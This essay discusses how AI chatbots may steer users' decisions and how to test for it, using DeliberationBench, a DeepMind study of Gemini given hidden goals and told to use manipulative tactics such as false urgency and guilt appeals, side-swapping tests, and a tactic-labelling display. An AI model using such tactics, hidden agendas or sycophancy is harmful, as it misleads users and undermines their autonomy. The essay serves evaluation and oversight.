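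A chatbot has to put something first, but that doesn't make every order acceptable. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes in how a choice is presented, conclude that deliberately choosing a presentation can't be manipulative, since there has to be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a passenger on a crowded subway car who is on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

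A fair rule for choosing which considerations to raise is a more realistic aim than neutrality. The model could raise the considerations that matter most to what the user wants, and apply the same standard to both options. People could agree to that rule without knowing which option it would favour in their case. It won't settle everything, because users often haven't decided what they want, and asking about their aims can itself suggest an answer.

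If a developer instead stops the model from giving any recommendations, that can mislead people too. Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, and says that the opposite vice is failing to offer helpful advice, or failing to stop a drunken guest from driving home. If the user plainly can't afford the repayments, a list of four points for buying and four against makes the decision look close when it isn't. A model that gives no opinion may also favour one side through its choice and order of points. Users can argue with a stated recommendation more easily than with a tendency that appears only in the order of a list.

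Good advice can also make people more autonomous. Telling someone about the fees, for example, makes them better able to carry out their own plans. A recommendation can do the same if users can see why the model made it or have good reason to trust the model on that subject. As Hardwig argued, it is often rational to rely on someone else's reasons. Taking a reliable adviser's word is therefore different from being steered, although it leaves people more exposed if the adviser changes.

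There is no neutral tone either. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) discuss chatbots that talk as if they cared about their users. They argue that a colder system is "differently unsafe", because people in distress can be hurt when nobody seems to take them seriously. They think the harm usually comes from how a relationship develops over many conversations, so removing sympathetic phrases from single answers won't prevent it. This is an ethical argument that they did not test on users. If they are right, one conversation about a flat may be too little evidence to judge a warm framing, because the same phrases matter more if the user has come to depend on the chatbot's approval.

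### When one source advises everyone

Nearly all these tests concern one adviser and one listener. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar examine AI that uses people's data to shape their behaviour. They consider objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation, and conclude that each is stronger against the whole system than against a single interaction. They think the underlying problem is one of legitimacy.

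Influence that is harmless to each person can add up across a population. Suppose a million undecided people each ask a friend whether to rent or buy. Half the friends favour renting and half favour buying, and each has a 2% chance of changing the decision. About 10,000 people switch to renting and 10,000 to buying, so the totals stay the same. If everyone instead asks a chatbot that favours renting and has the same 2% chance of changing each decision, about 20,000 people switch to renting and none to buying. A study of individual conversations would find nothing unusual, because the chatbot is no more persuasive than a friend.

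The total effect of the advice can matter to everyone, including people who never asked for it. Another 20,000 households looking to rent could push rents up, which would make the advice worse for the people who followed it.

Giving many people the same answer is not a problem in itself. If a chatbot gives a million people the right figure for fees, they are all better informed, and giving half of them a different figure for the sake of variety would only misinform them. Repetition at that scale is more worrying when reasonable people disagree about the answer, or when the source might be wrong and everyone would share the mistake.

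Scale also changes who has to explain their influence. A friend who prefers renting doesn't have to justify this to the public, but a government that set out to move 20,000 households into rented homes would have to defend the policy to voters. A model's unintended default can have the same effect without anyone having proposed it. A company can fairly say that it didn't know about a default it had never looked for. Once it has measured one, both keeping and replacing it are decisions, because either answer will reach the same millions of people.

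## How can a working model be tested for steering?

Both steering and good information change people's minds, so a company testing its model for steering needs to compare the model's influence with something other than zero influence. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx propose comparing it with how people's views change when they deliberate with other citizens.

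### Deliberation as a standard

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens about policies and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens then discuss the policies in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The organisers then repeat the survey. The change in opinion is an estimate of how the whole public's views would change if it had the time and information to consider the policies.

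Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals included paying every adult $1,000 a month, ranked-choice voting, and rules for how human-like a chatbot may be. The researchers asked each of 4,088 Americans to rate the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, before and after a conversation with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, for about ten minutes on average, and a control group talked about travel. In the policy discussions, the researchers gave the models only one standing instruction, which was not to reveal their names, so the models probably behaved much as they do for the public.

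Proposals that gained more support in deliberation also tended to gain more support after conversations with a model. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such pattern, so neither repeating the survey nor merely chatting with a model explains it.

The spread of opinion on the political proposals, measured by the standard deviation of people's ratings, fell by 0.13 points after deliberation and rose by 0.11 after the conversations with models, though the rise was not significantly larger than the change in the control group (p = 0.07). Deliberation also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could be responsible, but did not test this. A simpler possible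 explanation is that people meet their opponents in deliberation but not in a private chat.

The six models moved people in similar ways. The researchers found a significant difference between models on only one topic, emissions targets, and it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences on a single topic. Participants did rate GPT-5 as less enjoyable and compelling than most of the others. If the models' influence is this similar, comparing them with one another won't reveal a slant they share, which is a good reason to use an outside standard.

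### What a match with deliberation proves

Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because people can accept deliberation as fair without agreeing on where it should lead. However, the experiment checks only whether a model moves opinion in the same direction as deliberation, not how. If deliberation raised support for ranked-choice voting, a model that gave people only the arguments in favour would match it. The researchers acknowledge that a model may change minds by very different means than deliberation does.

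A correlation can also hide a general slant. Suppose deliberation changes support for four proposals by −0.6, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.6 points, while a model that increases support for every proposal changes it by +0.4, +0.8, +1.2 and +1.6. The correlation is 1, although the model moved people the wrong way on two proposals and too far on the other two. Reporting the average difference between the two sets of changes, here 1 point, would reveal this slant.

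A slant on a single proposal would hardly affect a correlation across 65 of them, yet that proposal might be the one a company cares about. Half of the topics concern how chatbots should behave, so the companies have a stake in the answers. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large mismatch separately, and would be especially concerned about any that benefit the company that made the model.

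Deliberation may be a poor standard, because somebody has to choose the briefing materials and no choice is completely free of bias. The polls also become outdated, which is why the researchers left out immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A model might also do better than deliberation by giving people important information that the experts had missed. A mismatch is therefore a reason to look more closely at a model, but it doesn't prove that the model steers people.

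The researchers also warn developers against training models to match the polls. This training would reward whatever moved people in the approved direction, and flattery or a well-chosen omission might earn that reward as easily as a good argument. The model would then score well on the benchmark because it had learned to steer people.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Another approach is to examine what the model writes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of Gemini 3 Pro that separately measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (its "propensity") and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour (its "efficacy").

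The nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant rated their preference from 0 to 100 on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. About a third of them then read six cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini, which had a secret goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers told some versions to use manipulative tactics, and gave others only the goal and an instruction not to deceive people or make things up. Afterwards, participants rated their preference again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers explained at the end that the funds, supplements and charities were fictitious.

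The table shows how many people changed sides when given arguments against their original preference, either on cards or by the model. The percentages come from the researchers' published counts.

| | Read cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards were slanted too, so the differences show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The model's full effect could be larger. Gemini also affected what people did with their money. About 60% of people who talked to it about investments staked some of an extra bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. Its effect on donations was not significant.

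To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check the conversations about public policy for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, sowing doubt about other sources, sowing doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. The judging model found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the goal.

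Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but changed hardly any more minds about policy. Most of its influence on policy views probably came from ordinary one-sided argument. The researchers conclude that developers can't infer a model's success from how often it uses manipulative tactics, or the reverse.

Instructions to manipulate did lead significantly more people to change sides about supplements, and significantly more to become firmer in an existing view about supplements or investments. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether extra tactics caused these differences.

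They also found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, and maligning others with larger ones. But a model may appeal to fear because someone is already resisting, and that resistance would also explain the smaller change, so the finding doesn't show that frightening people backfires.

### What the count leaves out

The eight tactics do not include leaving out half the evidence, so a chatbot that gave a user only the true advantages of renting could score zero for propensity even though it had steered the user. Both versions of Gemini argued for one side throughout, and the judge found no listed tactic in most of their responses. A low count is therefore evidence that a model rarely uses the listed tactics, but not that it presents a question fairly.

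Both versions also had a goal that an ordinary assistant wouldn't have. The ones closest to ordinary use were conversations in which Gemini was told to help simulated users decide. The judge found tactics in 1.9% of those responses. When Gemini had a goal, the rates with simulated users were more than double those with real people, so real users of an ordinary assistant might encounter such tactics even less often.

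The judge is a weak point. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57.3% of a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, and their agreement with the judge was only slightly above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed even less with the non-expert raters.

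Such mistakes matter most when manipulation is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of manipulative responses and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. If it flags 8.8% of all responses, the true rate is (8.8 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 4.5%, roughly half the flagged rate. If it flags 30.3%, the true rate is 29.8%, almost the same as the flagged rate. A developer who wants to know how often an ordinary model manipulates people would therefore need human reviewers to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged responses.

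Results from one country may not apply in another. People in India differed significantly from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, sometimes because they changed their beliefs less and sometimes because they acted on them more. A company with users in many countries can't assume that a test on Americans applies to its other users.

### Swapping the sides

A reader can't easily see what an answer omits, but comparing two answers can reveal it. To test for even-handedness, testers give a model the same request twice with the political sides swapped. They might ask for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and then for one against it. If one essay is detailed and confident while the other is short and full of warnings, the testers can conclude, without deciding which side is right, that the model has treated the two sides differently.

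Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated itself even-handed in 94% of pairs and Llama 4 in 66%. Using a model to grade itself is an obvious weakness, although Anthropic reported broadly similar results when GPT-5 was the grader. The models are no longer current, but developers can repeat the test on any new model in hours because it needs no human participants.

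A model can treat both sides equally and still be inaccurate. If the evidence clearly supports one side of a factual question, writing an equally confident essay for each side will mislead the readers of one of them. A sycophantic model could also get a perfect score for equal treatment by giving everyone an excellent case for the opinion they already hold. Developers have reason to expect this, since *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* reports OpenAI's observation that people who rate answers for training tend to prefer responses that match their politics.

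Testers can look for these other faults by changing something else between the two requests.

| What the tester changes | What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The side the user wants argued | The two answers show equal care | A political slant |
| Which way the user is leaning | The main considerations stay the same | Sycophancy |
| A fact that matters, such as the cost of buying a flat | The advice changes if the fact is decisive | Advice that doesn't depend on reasons |
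| The order in which the user names the options | The recommendation stays the same | An arbitrary default |

These tests would work for personal advice as well as politics. The third test applies the idea that legitimate influence should track reasons. However, testers would need many versions of each request, because a model's answers to the same request vary.

None of these comparisons measures what happens to users. Two answers can differ without changing anyone's mind, and both may be persuasive even if they are equally balanced. Swapping is best for finding possible faults with little effort, so researchers can test the most serious ones on people.

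### Showing users the tactics

Developers could also try to expose steering to users while it happens. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a display that greatly reduced people's movement towards a chatbot's harmful hidden goal. After the chatbot's third reply, the display interrupts the conversation to warn that the chatbot may be manipulative. It then labels each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users can open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic and the aim it may serve.

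The display worked where general warnings about slanted autocomplete had not, perhaps because it pointed to particular phrases. But its users also saw a prominent warning that the chatbot could be manipulative, and no group in the study saw only that warning, so we can't tell how much the labels contributed.

The display also relied on information it would lack in real use. The researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic and write down its plan before each reply, and the display took its labels from that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model's agreement with them was close to chance (0.01 to 0.11). A company could build such a display for a chatbot whose instructions it knows, but an outsider who wanted to protect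 users from someone else's chatbot would first need a much better way to detect tactics from the text.

The study also did not include an honest chatbot. Every participant with the display was talking to a model that was trying to mislead them, so rejecting its advice was usually right. If a detector often flagged good advice, people might learn to reject that too. Researchers could test this by giving people an honest chatbot and the same display, with some false alarms, and measuring how much useful advice they reject.

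Even with the labels, people seldom challenged the chatbot's motives. Of the 1,927 messages the researchers classified from people who had the display, 40.5% contained no resistance, 28.4% disputed the chatbot's arguments, and only 4.6% accused it of manipulation or asked whether it was manipulating them. People who more often went along with the chatbot also moved further towards its goal, but the researchers did not assign how people responded, so going along may reflect how persuaded they already were. Because complaints about manipulation were so rare, testers who search ordinary chat logs for them would miss many cases.

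### Developers' own rules

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* states that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, an early version of the Spec also ruled out steering by selective emphasis or omission. Testers could check for this by swapping the sides in a question or changing the user's stated leaning, then comparing the answers. A trial with users would show whether any imbalance affects them.

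However, the rule is partly a default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, which means that users and companies that build products on the model can override it. A campaign group could build a chatbot that argues for its cause, as long as the chatbot doesn't pretend to be neutral.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also bars a model from quietly applying a company's instructions in a way that misleads the user, if those instructions substantially change how it should respond. For example, a model instructed to use only metric units should tell a user who asks for miles that it can't answer in miles. But the rule exempts instructions that the company has explicitly marked as confidential, which could be the ones a user most needs to know about.

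Testers can check this by acting as the company. They could tell a model to favour renting, ask it a neutral question about housing, and see whether the answer gives any sign of the instruction. Repeating the test with the instruction marked confidential would show how much difference the exception makes in practice.

OpenAI can also give its models instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI wants its models to follow applicable instructions from the company as well as from developers and users. Users can't normally read OpenAI's instructions, because under the Model Spec, models should keep the full text private by default. Researchers could put the same questions to ChatGPT and to the same model through OpenAI's interface for developers, where they write the instructions themselves. If the two sets of answers consistently favoured different sides, that would need explaining,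 although the cause may be a harmless difference between the services, such as whether they search the web.

For medical, legal and financial questions, the Model Spec tells the model to inform users but leave definitive advice to professionals. In its example of a good answer to someone who asks about buying a particular share, the model doesn't recommend for or against it, but adds that index funds suit most people better. This default could reach millions of people. It is also public, so users can question it and testers can check whether the model departs from it when someone's circumstances call for something else.

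OpenAI has published *Model Spec Evals*, a set of prompts and code for measuring how well a model follows the whole Model Spec. These tests can catch a biased answer, but they can't show how users' views change over a conversation.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a more direct rule against manipulation. Claude may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should also offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society. Under the constitution, it is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

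Counting tactics could check part of the rule on emotion, but a judge would also have to decide whether each appeal suited the user's situation. To test the rule on disclosure, researchers could tell users afterwards how the model had influenced them. In the DISARM study, people rated the chatbot's advice lower once they learned its hidden aim, and on most measures the drop was sharper for those without the display. An ordinary model has no secret aim to reveal, but researchers could tell users about a measured tendency, such as how often it recommends renting to people in similar situations, and ask if they still trust its advice. To test the concern about scale, researchers would have to add up small shifts over many conversations, since each shift might look harmless by itself.

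### What the law requires

Hewitt and colleagues cite European and American policy as reasons developers may need to measure their models' influence. The two differ in what they prohibit and whom they cover.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique meets three conditions. It must substantially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. And it must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Most of the influence described in the experiments so far would probably not meet the harm condition.

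A randomised trial can help test the condition about what people would otherwise have decided. In the policy experiment, 49% of people changed sides with the manipulative version of Gemini and 31% with the cards. The difference is 18 percentage points, so at least 18 of every 49 people who changed sides with Gemini (over a third) would not have done so if they had read the cards instead. The trial can't show which people those were, which could matter if one of them complained to a regulator.

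Significant harm is much harder to test, because researchers can't ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues used small sums of money and fictitious products for this reason. They point out that harm too small to matter to any one person may be large for a society. Regulators would therefore need real-world evidence, such as complaints, financial records or chat logs, and trials that test whether the model could have caused the harm.

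A US executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It tells developers not to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model can fail this standard without harming anyone. The order does not regulate chatbots that people use at home.

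The natural way to test a model for neutrality is to swap the sides in a question and compare the answers. The order's example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so a fair test would need topics on which each side suspects the other of dogma. Testing for truth-seeking requires questions with known answers, since a model could treat both sides equally and be wrong about both. Testing a model's answers cannot establish that a developer built in a bias intentionally. To establish intent, an agency would need to see the instructions given to the model, the guidance for the people who rated its answers, and any earlier tests in which the bias had appeared.

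### Testing a model that keeps changing

A passing result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record five changes to the style or tone of ChatGPT's Instant models between January and May 2026. One of them, in February, aimed to make the model more reliably put the most important information first when users ask for advice. This may improve the answers, but it also changes which consideration users read first, and so could change what they decide.

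The rules for models also change, as in August 2026, when OpenAI updated the Model Spec to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises and to add a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. A tester could check how a model handles false premises by asking the same question with and without one, such as that rent is always wasted money, and seeing whether the model corrects it.

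A trial with thousands of people takes months, so companies can't run one for every update. They could instead run the swapped requests each time and ask the model a fixed set of questions about personal decisions, to see whether it recommends each option as often as before. A large change would be a reason to test the new version on people before release. Outside researchers could ask the public product the same questions, but a company might train its models on any questions it knew about, so the researchers would have to keep some secret.
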